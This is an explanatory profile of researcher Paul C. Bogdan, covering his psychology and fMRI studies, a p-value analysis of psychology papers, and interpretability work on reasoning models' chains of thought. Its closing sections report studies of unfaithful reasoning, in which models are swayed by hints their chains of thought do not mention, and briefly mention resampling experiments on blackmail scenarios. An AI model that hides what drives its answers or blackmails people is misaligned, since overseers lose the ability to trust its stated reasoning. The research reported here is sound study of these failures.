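# Paul C. Bogdan: from cognitive neuroscience to the interpretability of reasoning models

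## Who is Paul C. Bogdan, and what did he study before language models?

Paul C. Bogdan is a cognitive neuroscientist who now works on interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, often by examining their internals. He received a PhD in psychology from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2024, and by September he was a postdoctoral researcher in Duke University's Department of Psychology and Neuroscience. In summer 2025, while still at Duke, he joined MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with mentors in AI safety. In 2026 he published work with the AI company Anthropic. He is not the Paul Bogdan who teaches engineering at the University of Southern California.

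Much of his early work relied on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner detects the change, so fMRI measures activity indirectly and rather slowly, across many thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels. Voxel readings mean little by themselves, but representational similarity analysis (RSA) makes them comparable with other data. The researcher takes a set of items, such as fifty pictures, and builds a table of how similar the brain's responses are for each pair. A second table can come from another source, such as people's ratings or a language model's internal numbers for the same items. If the two tables correlate, both systems treat the same pairs as similar. This comparison doesn't require matching individual voxels to individual numbers in the model.

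A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The numbers it computes while processing them are its activations. Each token has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer of the network reads from and adds to. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. For example, when a model processes the word "it", a head may draw on the earlier noun that "it" refers to. Some models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. This text is called the chain of thought, and a model trained to write a long one is called a reasoning model.

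### Emotion and memory at Illinois

In September 2020, the University of Illinois (2020) named Bogdan, then a graduate student in cognitive neuroscience, the first winner of its Thomas and Margaret Huang Graduate Fellowship. The award recognised work that used statistics and machine learning to study trust and productive social relationships. His doctoral thesis, *Reconciling evidence regarding the impact of emotion on relational memory* (Bogdan, 2024), was on a different subject. The thesis record lists Florin Dolcos as his adviser and Sanda Dolcos as a committee member. Both are professors at Illinois who study how emotion affects thinking.

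Psychologists broadly agree that emotion helps people remember things, but they disagree about how it affects memory for their surroundings. Someone who sees a car crash may remember the wreck vividly, but remembering which street it was on takes relational memory, the memory for links between an item and its context. Dolcos, Denkova and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating and linking divergent effects of emotion on cognition*, recount how evidence built up that emotion strengthens memory for items but weakens memory for those links. In one account, the amygdala, a small brain structure central to emotion, boosts the perirhinal cortex, which handles items, and works against the hippocampus, which ties items to their settings.

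Bogdan, Dolcos and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Opposing Effects of Emotion on Relational Memory*, ran three studies to find out why the evidence conflicted. They suspected that earlier experiments had confounded several factors, so they measured people's sense of recollecting the context separately from their accuracy in matching an item to the right context. They also used pictures in which item and background belonged together. Because a frightening object draws the eye and leaves less time for everything around it, they tracked where people looked and, in part of the work, cued them to concentrate on the context. One study took place remotely and used participants' own webcams for eye-tracking. The participants in the third study came from a larger project on mothers and young children.

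Emotion increased people's sense of recollecting the context, including when the matching test confirmed that they had it right. But it made people less accurate on the matching test overall, because the emotional item captured their attention. When the researchers adjusted statistically for where people had looked, emotion improved accuracy instead. Emotion also improved memory when the researchers told participants to attend to the context.

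The instruction result is the stronger evidence because the experimenters controlled attention directly instead of adjusting for it afterwards. The other result adjusted for gaze, which is an imperfect proxy for attention, and Bogdan later gave researchers a general warning that adjusting for a proxy leaves much of the underlying variable uncontrolled. Here, though, that flaw would tend to make the increase in accuracy look smaller, because any attention capture the adjustment missed would still lower accuracy.

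The team also had fMRI data from a subset of participants. When emotion was associated with better relational memory, activity increased in the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and the amygdala, and in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region on the lower side of the frontal lobe. Functional connectivity, the degree to which activity in different places rises and falls together, also increased within the temporal lobe and between the two regions. These results are evidence against the view that emotion helps memory for items while impairing the hippocampus. They don't prove the opposite mechanism, because regions can be active together without one driving the other. In a later review, Dolcos and colleagues built on these results to propose a model in which the amygdala's influences on item and relational memory reinforce each other. However, the review comes largely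 from the same laboratory, and they concede that no single theory covers everything known about emotion and memory.

*Take a look around* (2024), an article about the paper by the Beckman Institute in Illinois, where the team worked, connects the research to post-traumatic stress disorder. In this disorder, a memory can become separated from its original setting, so that unrelated cues trigger it. The researchers hope that training people to take in a whole scene could help, but the studies did not test this as a treatment.

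Bogdan's dissertation extends the question to time. Participants saw pictures in sequence, and they linked an unpleasant picture more strongly to the neutral one after it than to the neutral one before it. Recordings of electrical activity at the scalp suggested that attention was a driver of this asymmetry too. Much of his work in these years was about methods. Florin Dolcos's publication list at the University of Illinois includes a 2024 comparison of online eye-tracking with in-person data, and ConnSearch (2023), a framework for analysing functional connectivity that Bogdan and three co-authors designed to be interpretable and to work with small samples. Small samples are a persistent problem in brain imaging, where every participant needs scanner time, and they are closely related to the main subject of the study that brought him the most attention.

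### The study of four million p-values

Around 2012, many psychologists began to report that established findings failed when other teams repeated the experiments, a problem known as the replication crisis. Reformers pressed for larger samples, better statistical practices and preregistration, in which researchers file their plan before they collect data. In *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (2025), Bogdan tried to measure whether these reforms had worked.

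Bogdan analyzed p-values from 240,355 empirical articles from 2004 to 2024. A p-value is the probability of getting an effect at least as strong as the one observed if chance alone were at work, and psychologists conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05. Announcing the paper on Bluesky, Bogdan (2025) put the number of p-values at 4 million. For each article, he calculated the percentage of significant results that were only just significant, with p between .01 and .05. In his abstract, Bogdan calls these p-values weak, while journalists and later commentators mostly call them fragile.

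Why .01 should be a useful dividing line takes a short calculation. Statistical power is the chance that a study gets a significant result when the effect it is looking for is real, and psychologists usually aim for 80%. A study's result can be written as a z-score, the number of standard errors between the observed effect and zero. If researchers ran the same study over and over, the z-scores would scatter around an expected value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Significance at .05 needs a z-score of 1.96 or more. For 80% of runs to get there, the expected value has to lie 0.84 above that line, at about 2.80. The line for p below .01 is 2.58, and about 59% of runs clear it. The rest of the significant runs fall in between:

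(0.80 − 0.59) / 0.80 ≈ 0.26

So about 26% of the significant results from a study with 80% power should be fragile, and the same calculation gives the expected share at other levels of power. When a reader of his post *Statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond* (2025) asked whether his "around a quarter" came from data, Bogdan gave the same 26% figure and said it came from simulations. He also writes in the post that about two-fifths of the significant results from such a study should fall below .001, so very small p-values ought to be common when an effect is real and the study is large enough to detect it.

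| Chance of a significant result | Expected z-score | Share of significant results that are fragile |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no real effect) | 0 | 80% |
| 50% | 1.96 | 46% |
| 73% | 2.57 | 32% |
| 80% | 2.80 | 26% |
| 95% | 3.60 | 11% |

A share far above 26% across a whole literature suggests that many studies were too small for the effects they tested. It can also suggest selective reporting, such as p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and publish whichever one gives a p-value below .05. This produces a surplus of results just under that threshold.

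The share of fragile results across psychology fell from about 32% to about 26% over the period, and every subdiscipline improved. Bogdan links part of the change to larger samples. He discusses this in *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, an Association for Psychological Science article for a wider audience. The median social psychology study had about 80 to 100 participants for much of the decade ending in 2014 and now has about 250. Samples in cognitive, developmental and clinical psychology are 50% to 100% larger than they were ten years ago.

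Weak p-values matter because findings that have them replicate less often. Bogdan's statistics post reports that psychology studies whose main effects had p-values of .005 or less replicated 74% of the time, against 28% for those between .005 and .05. Papers in which more than a third of the significant p-values were above .01 replicated 33% of the time, against 62% for papers with a smaller share. These gaps are large enough to justify using p-values to follow a field over time, but they are a poorer guide to any single paper. More than a quarter of the weaker findings replicated and about a quarter of the stronger ones did not, so his advice to stop reading a paper when most of its p-values are fragile seems a little hasty.

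Bogdan also studied whether the profession rewards robust work. Papers with stronger results already received more citations before the crisis, and the association has since grown. The change was sharper among the most prestigious journals, which used to publish less robust results than average and now publish more robust ones. Researchers at the highest-ranked universities, however, tend to publish the weakest p-values, so Bogdan concludes that robust work is still not tied to career success as one would hope.

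However, by relating the words in each article to its p-values, he estimated that two-thirds of the link with university rank arises because researchers at highly ranked universities prefer laborious, expensive and subtle topics, which yield weaker results wherever people study them. The word "group", for example, goes with weaker p-values, probably because comparing groups of people gives less power than comparing the same people under different conditions. Memory research, his own main area, yields weaker results than questionnaire studies of personality. Retrieval is probabilistic, so an experiment needs many trials, and it may need a second session on another day to make the test hard enough. All of this costs money and keeps samples small. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the prestige gap reflects what these researchers choose to study rather than how careful they are. But vocabulary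 only approximates a topic's difficulty, and the estimate leaves a third of the gap unexplained.

The study was mostly well received. In Science's *‘A Big Win’*, Mark Rubin, a psychologist at Durham University who was not involved in the study, called it thorough and impressive. He said it was consistent with other signs of improvement, including a separate preprint on rising sample sizes.

The most detailed criticism came from Peter Ellis's statistics blog. Ellis first argued that the fall in the fragile share from 32% to 26% was weak evidence of progress, but he softened that view after a discussion on Bluesky. In freerangestats.info's *More on power and 'fragile' p-values* (2025), he reported 1.32 million simulated experiments, each comparing two groups. He set the sample size to give 80% power to detect a planned difference, then varied the true difference separately. When the true difference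 matched the plan, about 26% of significant results were fragile. The figure was 80% when there was no true difference, and well below 10% when the true difference was much larger than planned. Researchers usually plan for the smallest effect they would care to detect, so if their theories are sound, the real effects should often be larger and the fragile share should be below 26%. Ellis concluded that the decline was a good thing, but thought 26% was probably still too high. He also called 26% a very artificial benchmark and said nobody could be sure what had caused the decline.

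He is right about the benchmark, and the table above shows why. The fall from 32% to 26% would mean that typical power rose from 73% to 80% only if every study had the same power. A literature in which 78% of significant results come from studies with 95% power and the other 22% are false positives would also have a fragile share of 26% (0.78 × 11% + 0.22 × 80%). Readers would want to treat this literature very differently from one in which every study has 80% power, but they can't distinguish the two from the average alone.

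The fragile share also depends on which p-values are counted. An article's 17 or so often include tests of things nobody doubted, such as whether frightening pictures frightened people. Tiny p-values from these tests lower the fragile share without supporting the main claim. The measure also behaves oddly at the significance threshold. When a result moves from p = .06 to p = .04, the evidence gets stronger, but the article's fragile share rises because the result did not count before. Statisticians have made a similar complaint about p-curve, an older method that judges a set of studies by the distribution of its significant p-values. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, replied that this matters little in practice and that common procedures such as excluding outliers behave the same way. That reply seems reasonable for a trend over 240,000 articles, but it is less convincing for an article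 with only four or five significant results.

None of this gives much reason to doubt that psychology's reported results have become statistically stronger, but the cause is harder to settle. The trend appears in every subdiscipline, so a shift from weak subfields to strong ones cannot fully explain it. Researchers within each subfield may also have moved towards cheap online studies that easily recruit hundreds of people, which would improve the p-values even if the questions were worse. For fields like his own, Bogdan argues that a design with limited statistical power can have other strengths, such as clearer evidence of cause and effect, and that psychologists should find ways to support costly research rather than do less of it. He advises people who study language models to collect more data if they get a p-value between .01 and .05, because data in that field is usually cheap.

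## How did he move from brain imaging to language models?

Bogdan worked with language models at Duke before he joined MATS. In one of his Duke studies, he used a model to help interpret brain scans. Bogdan, Cabeza and Davis (2025) posted the study as a preprint in June 2025. In March 2026, Bogdan, Howard and colleagues (2026) published the final version, *Mapping concept and relational semantic representation in the brain*, in Current Biology.

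### Concepts and relations in the brain

The researchers wanted to find where the brain represents the relation between two things, separately from the things themselves. Bogdan used the example of fire and smoke when he announced the preprint on Bluesky. Earlier research had mapped how the brain represents fire (hot and bright) and smoke (grey and airy), but not how it represents the link between them.

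To quantify such links, the team gave a language model short texts about pairs of scenes and objects. From the model's residual stream, they extracted a relational embedding for each pair, a list of numbers that reflects how the scene and object go together. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) used one such method, writing each pair as a phrase, such as "In a farm, a tractor", and recording the model's activations at the word for the object. By that point, attention heads have brought in information about the farm, so the activations at "tractor" can reflect both items and how they fit together.

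The embeddings might still have missed the relation between the scene and the object, so the team tested them against behavioural data from 636 people. The embeddings contained separate information about the scene and the object, as well as about the relation between them.

The team then used RSA to compare the embeddings with fMRI data from 60 people. RSA can separate concepts from relations because object-scene pairs that are similar in one can differ in the other. For example, a tractor on a farm has the same object as a tractor in a bedroom, but the same relation as a bed in a bedroom, because both objects belong where they are. A brain region that responds similarly to the tractor on the farm and the bed in the bedroom is therefore likely to represent the relation.

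The occipital and inferior temporal lobes, at the back and underside of the brain, mainly represented concepts in isolation. Parietal regions, towards the top and back, represented concepts and also strongly represented relations. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (on the upper side of the frontal lobe) and the basal ganglia (a group of structures deep in the brain) represented relations but very little about the concepts. In the parietal and prefrontal areas and the striatum, which is part of the basal ganglia, the strength of the relational representation also varied with how participants reasoned about the scenes and objects. The preprint abstract for *Mapping concept and relational semantic representation in the brain* includes no parietal result and reports relational coding only in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia.

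Gallant Lab's *Representations of semantic relations in the human cerebral cortex* (2026) reports less separation. People answered questions about more than 1,000 pairs of concepts, such as whether a bicycle has a wheel as a part, and the same temporal, parietal and prefrontal regions encoded both relations and concepts. The two studies agree about parietal cortex but not about prefrontal cortex, possibly because their methods differ. The Gallant Lab fitted a model to every voxel, which can pick up weak information that RSA misses when it compares whole patterns. The evidence that prefrontal cortex represents relations is therefore stronger than the evidence that it represents little else.

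Researchers also disagree about what a match between a language model and a brain shows. Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, criticises another group for inferring shared computational principles from similar representations. Murphy argues that similarity can narrow down the possible mechanisms but can't identify one. This objection has less force against Bogdan and colleagues, who used the model mainly as a measuring tool. Their map requires the embeddings to describe relations accurately, but it doesn't require the brain to compute relations the way a language model does.

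### What the layers of a model do

Bogdan had posted his paper on scaling in January 2025, five months before the preprint. A language model is a stack of identical layers, which researchers often describe as a hierarchy in which early layers process grammar, middle layers process meaning, and late layers combine information from the whole text. Much of the evidence for this description came from older models, and most studies followed only one kind of information. Bogdan wanted to know whether it held for current models and for increasingly abstract information.

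He gave short texts to Llama-3.2-3b, a small model from Meta with 28 layers, and trained probes on the activations at each layer. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a given piece of information from activations. He then tested each probe on texts that weren't used to train it. The information is easiest to read at the layers where the probes are most accurate.

| What the probe had to detect | Example text | Best layers (of 28) |
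|---|---|---|
| A property of one object, such as being edible | "An apple" | 2–7 |
| A relation between two items | "A church and organ" | 8–12 |
| Whether a four-item analogy is valid | "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" | 10–15 |

Some of the tests guarded against shortcuts. In one, the probe had to predict whether an animal would eat a food. Bogdan trained it on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, and vice versa, so it couldn't succeed by memorising which foods went with a "yes". For the harder analogies, he swapped only the last two items ("a chicken and an egg"). Both halves still contained related words, so the probe could detect the error only by using information about all four items.

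These results support the hierarchy, although the gap between relations and analogies is small. Bogdan then added about 100 words of unrelated filler after each text and read the activations at the last filler word. The probes still performed well above chance, but they worked best at deeper layers. He took this as a sign that late layers compress earlier text in general, including simple facts about two objects, rather than holding only abstract summaries.

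In the larger model, Llama-3.3-70b-Instruct, which has 80 layers, information about relations and analogies peaked around layers 12 to 16, fell, and peaked again around layers 25 to 33. During the dip, information from the texts buried behind filler was rising. Bogdan suggested that the model may have two hierarchies, one for phrases and another for the wider context, or that it may use the wider context to update its first reading of the phrase. He called both ideas speculation.

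He described the double peak as an emergent property of scaling, meaning it appears only in larger models, but his evidence is mixed. In a revised write-up for the forum LessWrong, *I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results* (2025), he reported that the results replicated in Qwen-2.5-72b, another 80-layer model, but not in DeepSeek-V2.5-236b, which is larger. The DeepSeek model is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only some parts of the network. The double peak may therefore depend on the design or the number of layers as much as on size.

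Bogdan also found that in the back half of the large model, the attention output seemed to alternate from layer to layer between carrying more and less of this information. Changes in probe accuracy from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −.33 with the changes that followed, and he proposed that neighbouring layers coordinate. But random variation would produce the same pattern. If one layer happens to score high, accuracy rises at that layer and falls at the next, and purely independent variation gives a correlation of −.5. The small model had a similar value, −.41. In the large model, unlike the small one, the same layers scored high or low across different experiments. This makes measurement noise a poor explanation, but some layers may simply carry more of this information than others, without any coordination between neighbours.

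Later work gives another reason to be careful with the idea of a hierarchy. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found that a model's prediction error falls in inverse proportion to its depth. They think this is probably because many layers do similar work and average out one another's errors, instead of each building on the last. Both findings could be true, since information can gradually become easier or harder to read across layers that do similar work. Probes can't settle the matter, because the model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read.

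### MATS 8.0

Bogdan joined MATS 8.0, the summer 2025 cohort, under Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the computations inside a neural network.

Nanda's stream, the group he mentored, had an exploration phase and then a research phase. Eight scholars in Bogdan's cohort reached the research phase, five of them with little experience of mechanistic interpretability. Another eight to ten people who did only the exploration phase wrote papers with Nanda's help. Under his terms for the next cohort, applicants spent about 12 hours on a research problem they chose. About 32 of them would enter a five-week online phase ending in a two-week sprint in pairs, and about eight would continue to twelve weeks of in-person research in Berkeley. Each pair would write a paper and meet Nanda for an hour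 and a half a week.

That summer, Bogdan wrote on his LessWrong profile that he was focusing on interpreting chain of thought. In a post about this work, he and his co-authors explained that it was difficult because standard mechanistic interpretability studies how a model produces a single token, whereas a chain of thought is a sequence of reasoning steps that can take thousands of tokens. He also continued to work in neuroscience. In March 2026, Cao, Bogdan and colleagues presented a poster, *Hippocampal and cortical coding of relational memory types*, on an fMRI experiment about how people remember the way two objects are related. The poster still listed him at Duke.

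### Statistics for interpretability

Interpretability researchers have not always relied much on formal statistics. A 2024 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, argued that summary numbers can mislead a young field that doesn't yet know what to measure, and said that such research lacks tools like statistical significance "to fall back on". During MATS, Bogdan published *Statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*, which drew heavily on his experience with brain data. His views on p-values followed from his study of psychology papers, but the most useful part of the advice is about independence.

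Two observations are independent if knowing one doesn't help a researcher predict the other. Observations in brain data often aren't independent. In Bogdan's example, Alex and Bailey both see a picture of a cow and a picture of a dead body. Alex's responses to the two pictures may correlate at about .50, while Alex's and Bailey's responses to the same cow correlate at about .02. An analysis that treats every scan as a separate observation can therefore detect differences between people instead of between pictures.

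To show that language models have the same problem, he recorded a small reasoning model's activations at every token while it answered 50 questions, then trained a classifier to identify which answer a token came from. Chance accuracy was about 2%, but the classifier scored over 90% because neighbouring tokens have very similar activations. He admitted the score was high enough to make him worry about an error, though another type of classifier still reached 65%. If tokens from each answer were in both the training and test sets, a probe trained to detect whether the model's answer was correct could score well by recognising the 50 answers, without learning anything about correctness.

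Bogdan's remedy is to keep all the data from one answer on the same side of the split, or to use only one data point from each answer. He had done something similar in the scaling paper, keeping phrases with the same object together. For correlations, he recommends calculating one result per answer and then averaging. In a paper from his time at MATS, he and his co-authors compared two measures of how sentences affect one another, across 20 chains of thought with 1,000 to 40,000 data points each. Pooling all the data would have given a tiny p-value almost regardless of whether the measures were really related. Instead, they reported that the correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 chains. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would happen about four times in 10,000. At least 11 positives out of 20 would happen by chance about 41% of the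 time, however many data points each chain contained.

He also warns against judging an effect by its size alone. For example, the correlation between the size of school lunches and exam results might be .05 across individual students but .20 across school averages, even though the lunches have the same effect in both cases. Averaging removes much of the variation between students. For the same reason, a probe with moderate accuracy on a single token may be more impressive than a more accurate one that uses a whole response.

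Bogdan points out that adding a third variable that might explain a result to a linear regression removes only that variable's linear effect. For example, the distance between two tokens rarely has a linear effect on how similar their activations are, so it is better to compare pairs of tokens that are the same distance apart. If a rough control shrinks an effect by a third or a half, he suspects that a thorough one could remove it entirely.

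He prefers simple methods that readers will recognise. For complicated analyses he recommends permutation tests, in which the researcher shuffles the labels, reruns the whole analysis at least 100 times and checks how often the shuffled labels give a result as strong as the real one. These tests also partly address the worry in the Transformer Circuits essay. Researchers still have to decide what to measure, but the tests can show whether an unfamiliar measure gives strong results even when there is no real effect.

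His most contestable advice is that researchers can usually ignore the assumptions behind statistical tests, except for independence and the absence of extreme outliers. A commenter objected that this is unsafe for the Pearson correlation, the standard measure of how closely two variables follow a straight line. The paper Bogdan had cited covered the case where the variables are independent. The usual tests are reliable in that case, but they can fail badly when the variables are related in other ways.

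The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Rescale both variables to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If their true correlation is zero, the variance of the measured correlation in a large sample of size n is approximately

m / n, where m is the average of x²y²

The usual test assumes that m is 1, as it is for independent variables. But two variables can have zero correlation and still tend to be extreme at the same time. For example, m is 2 in a common heavy-tailed distribution, the bivariate t-distribution with six degrees of freedom. A test designed to give false positives 5% of the time would then give them about 17% of the time.

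The commenter suggested a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and uses the spread of the resulting correlations as the margin of error. Bogdan accepted that the shape of the data affects the p-value and said he had usually made his point about t-tests comparing two groups. He asked whether a Spearman correlation, which replaces each value with its rank, would also solve the problem, though he noted that it measures something different. It would help, because ranks limit the influence of extreme values, but it wouldn't solve the problem completely, because the usual Spearman p-value also assumes that the two variables are independent when there is no effect. The bootstrap is better for anyone who wants a margin of error for the Pearson correlation itself.

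### What interpretability owes to neuroscience

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability inherited almost all of its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of thought through networks of simple units. Researchers often call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it hasn't yet agreed on a set of these. The inherited ideas include that networks represent things and that a representation can be spread across many neurons. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with biological neurons in 1959. They also disable parts of a network (ablation), as neuroscientists do by cooling or burning brain tissue.

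Sharkey's best evidence comes from the history of the two fields. In the late 2010s, interpretability researchers were troubled by artificial neurons that responded to several unrelated things. Neuroscientists already knew of such neurons in the brain and called this mixed selectivity. From 2022, interpretability researchers tackled the problem with sparse dictionary learning, which breaks activations into a large set of patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Neuroscientists had used this method since 1996.

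Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* describes progress in computational neuroscience as slow and the current approach to interpretability as in crisis. It tentatively proposes breaking down a network's weights instead of its activations. Sharkey also grants that interpretability could count as pre-paradigmatic if one views it as a branch of machine learning.

Bogdan said people sometimes ask him whether neuroscience is informative for interpretability, and he was only partly persuaded that it is. Many of these ideas, he said, date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped far more, so he thought it a stretch to credit them to neuroscience. He acknowledged that neuroscientists kept working on them while computer science departments mostly set them aside. But he doubted that advances in computational neuroscience between 1990 and 2020 had contributed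 much to interpretability.

He thought some of the parallels in method were superficial. Ablation is common in both fields, but turning something up or down is the most basic kind of experiment in any science, and he had no doubt that interpretability researchers would have come to it without neuroscience. He found a more specific parallel in dimensionality reduction, which compresses activations into a few dimensions so that researchers can look for structures such as cycles. He concluded that if one has to choose an existing paradigm other than machine learning, computational neuroscience is the best candidate, but he called this "a low bar".

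His question about what would have happened without neuroscience is a good challenge to crediting the field for ablation, but a weaker one for sparse dictionary learning. Bogdan quoted Sharkey's mention of sparse coding, the idea behind that method, but didn't discuss it. The method dates from 1996, within the period he doubted, and interpretability researchers later made it one of their main tools. They might have invented it independently, but neuroscience had it a quarter of a century earlier.

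## What did he and his collaborators find about how reasoning models reach answers?

In 2025, Bogdan and his collaborators published two papers and a forum post on how a reasoning model's chain of thought leads to its answer. He worked most closely with Uzay Macar, who was also at MATS. The two were equal first authors of both papers, with the name order decided by coin flip each time. Neel Nanda was the main supervisor.

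In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences in a chain of thought that most affect what comes after, which they called thought anchors. Arthur Conmy, who shared senior authorship with Nanda, proposed the paper's main method, resampling. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) then applied resampling to blackmail, misleading hints and hiring decisions. Senthooran Rajamanoharan proposed that paper's method of repeatedly removing an idea to see how often the model returns to it.

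### Why they studied sentences

A reasoning model draws each token at random from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to many different chains of thought. To find out what a step contributes, the team therefore had the model generate many continuations, called rollouts, from the same point and compared the results.

Bigelow and colleagues had already done something similar with individual tokens in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. When a reader asked about the difference, Bogdan's team agreed the approaches were similar but said working with sentences let them sort the steps by function. Bogdan and Macar also noted that a chain has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens, and a sentence often makes a single point.

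The team's other reason was that reasoning models write much more. On hard multiple-choice questions, a reasoning version of a large Llama model wrote about ten times as many sentences as the ordinary version when the latter was told to think step by step. A longer chain gives the model more chances to correct itself, so an early mistake may matter less. The team also suspected that reasoning models plan more, but said they had no evidence for this.

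### Replacing one sentence at a time

In the version of *Thought Anchors* before an October 2025 revision, the main experiments used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model. The team picked ten hard math problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each, they took one chain of thought that reached the right answer and one that didn't. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

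To measure the importance of a sentence S, they ran 100 rollouts that kept S and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote something else in its place. Everything before S was the same in both sets, so any systematic difference in the final answers had to come from S. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

importance(S) = Σ p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a))

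The sum runs over the possible final answers. q(a) is the share of rollouts ending in answer a when S stays, and p(a) is the share when a different sentence replaces it. Suppose there is only one wrong answer, and the model is right 80% of the time with S and 30% without it. The importance is then about 0.58. If accuracy falls only to 75%, the importance is about 0.007.

The model often replaces a sentence with a paraphrase, which shows little about whether the idea mattered, so the team kept only replacements with a different meaning. They used a separate language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. A replacement counted as different if its similarity to the original was below 0.8, the median for such pairs.

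The team acknowledged that this filter makes some estimates noisy, because it may leave fewer than ten rollouts. With two equally likely answers, comparing 10 rollouts with 100 would give an average importance of about 0.055 even if the sentence had no effect. Calculations produced fewer different replacements than plans did, so noise would tend to make calculations look more important than they are.

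Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those in which the model went back on an earlier step, influenced the final answer more than sentences that calculated something or recalled a fact. The same pattern appeared in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

Earlier researchers had often measured a sentence's importance by interrupting the model and forcing it to answer. When Bogdan and colleagues tried this, calculations ranked as the most important sentences. The forced answer changes once the model has done the arithmetic, but an earlier plan may already have made that arithmetic almost inevitable, in which case the plan ranks as more important under resampling.

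### The sentence that turned 20 into 19

One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits, or bits, the hexadecimal (base 16) number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four bits, which would give 20 for five digits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero isn't counted.

The model started with the shortcut and reached 20 bits in sentence 8. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the rollouts became steadily less accurate. In sentence 12 the model wrote that it should check the result, perhaps by looking for a leading zero. In sentence 13 it proposed converting the number to decimal first, and accuracy rose sharply. The decimal value is 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so it needs 19 bits.

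The paper lists five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13 in other rollouts. The two that led to the right answer proposed converting the number, either to decimal or step by step. One of the other three led to a wrong answer even though it noted that the first digit is 0110 in binary, which the shortcut doesn't take into account. Forcing the model to answer immediately would not have revealed the importance of sentence 13, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

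### Attention between sentences

The team also looked inside the model for signs of the same structure. For each attention head, they calculated how much attention each sentence received from later ones, ignoring sentences fewer than four apart. To find heads that concentrated on a few sentences, they used kurtosis, which measures how much extreme values dominate a distribution. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and would be about 98 if one sentence out of 100 received all the attention. The team called the heads with the highest kurtosis "receiver heads".

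Receiver heads mostly attended to sentences about planning, uncertainty or checking. Different receiver heads tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of .60. But randomly chosen heads had a correlation of .45, so much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

The team tested whether receiver heads mattered by disabling 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy on 32 problems fell from 64% to 28% when they disabled receiver heads, and to 37% when they disabled other heads from the same layers. The difference between 28% and 37% had a p-value of .02, and Bogdan's own advice for such a result would be to collect more data. *Exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads*, a follow-up by another researcher, tested whether disabling receiver heads changed the importance of planning and uncertainty sentences, but it used one problem and 12 rollouts,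 too few to support firm conclusions.

Attention doesn't prove influence, so the team also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. In the hexadecimal problem, this linked the doubt in sentence 12 to sentence 43, where the model identified two conflicting answers, and to sentence 66, where it explained that leading zeros don't count. However, the model returned to 20 bits two sentences after that explanation, and in sentence 71 it was still working out which answer was correct.

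The three methods agreed only modestly:

| Methods compared | Average rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads and resampling | .22 | .17 to .30 |
| Blocked attention and resampling | .20 | .12 to .27 |
| Receiver heads and blocked attention | .19 | .10 to .28 |

Some disagreement is natural because resampling includes indirect effects that pass through other sentences, while blocking attention is meant to isolate direct ones. For sentences fewer than five apart, where direct effects should matter more, the correlation between these two methods rose to .34. Resampling is also noisy, and blocking attention puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training. The results are good evidence for the general claim that plans and doubts matter more than calculations, but a sentence's high score on one method is weak evidence that it would score high on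 another.

### Unfaithful reasoning as a series of nudges

A chain of thought is unfaithful if it leaves out something that influenced the answer. Anthropic had tested for this by planting a hint about the answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentioned using it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues including Conmy, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, found that models could also be unfaithful on realistic questions without a planted hint.

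In July 2025, *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* (Paul B, Macar and colleagues, 2025; Paul B is Bogdan's name on the forum) argued that in such cases the hint makes some steps slightly more likely than others, and these nudges add up. The model learns to write whatever helps it reach correct answers, the paper argued, and mentioning a hint usually doesn't help. Many researchers had suspected instead that the model settles on an answer first and then makes up reasons for it.

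In their illustration, a sentence supporting the hinted answer has a 5% chance of appearing without the hint and a 10% chance with it. If a chain has 30 sentences, each drawn independently, the hint would raise the chance of at least three supporting sentences from 19% to 59%.

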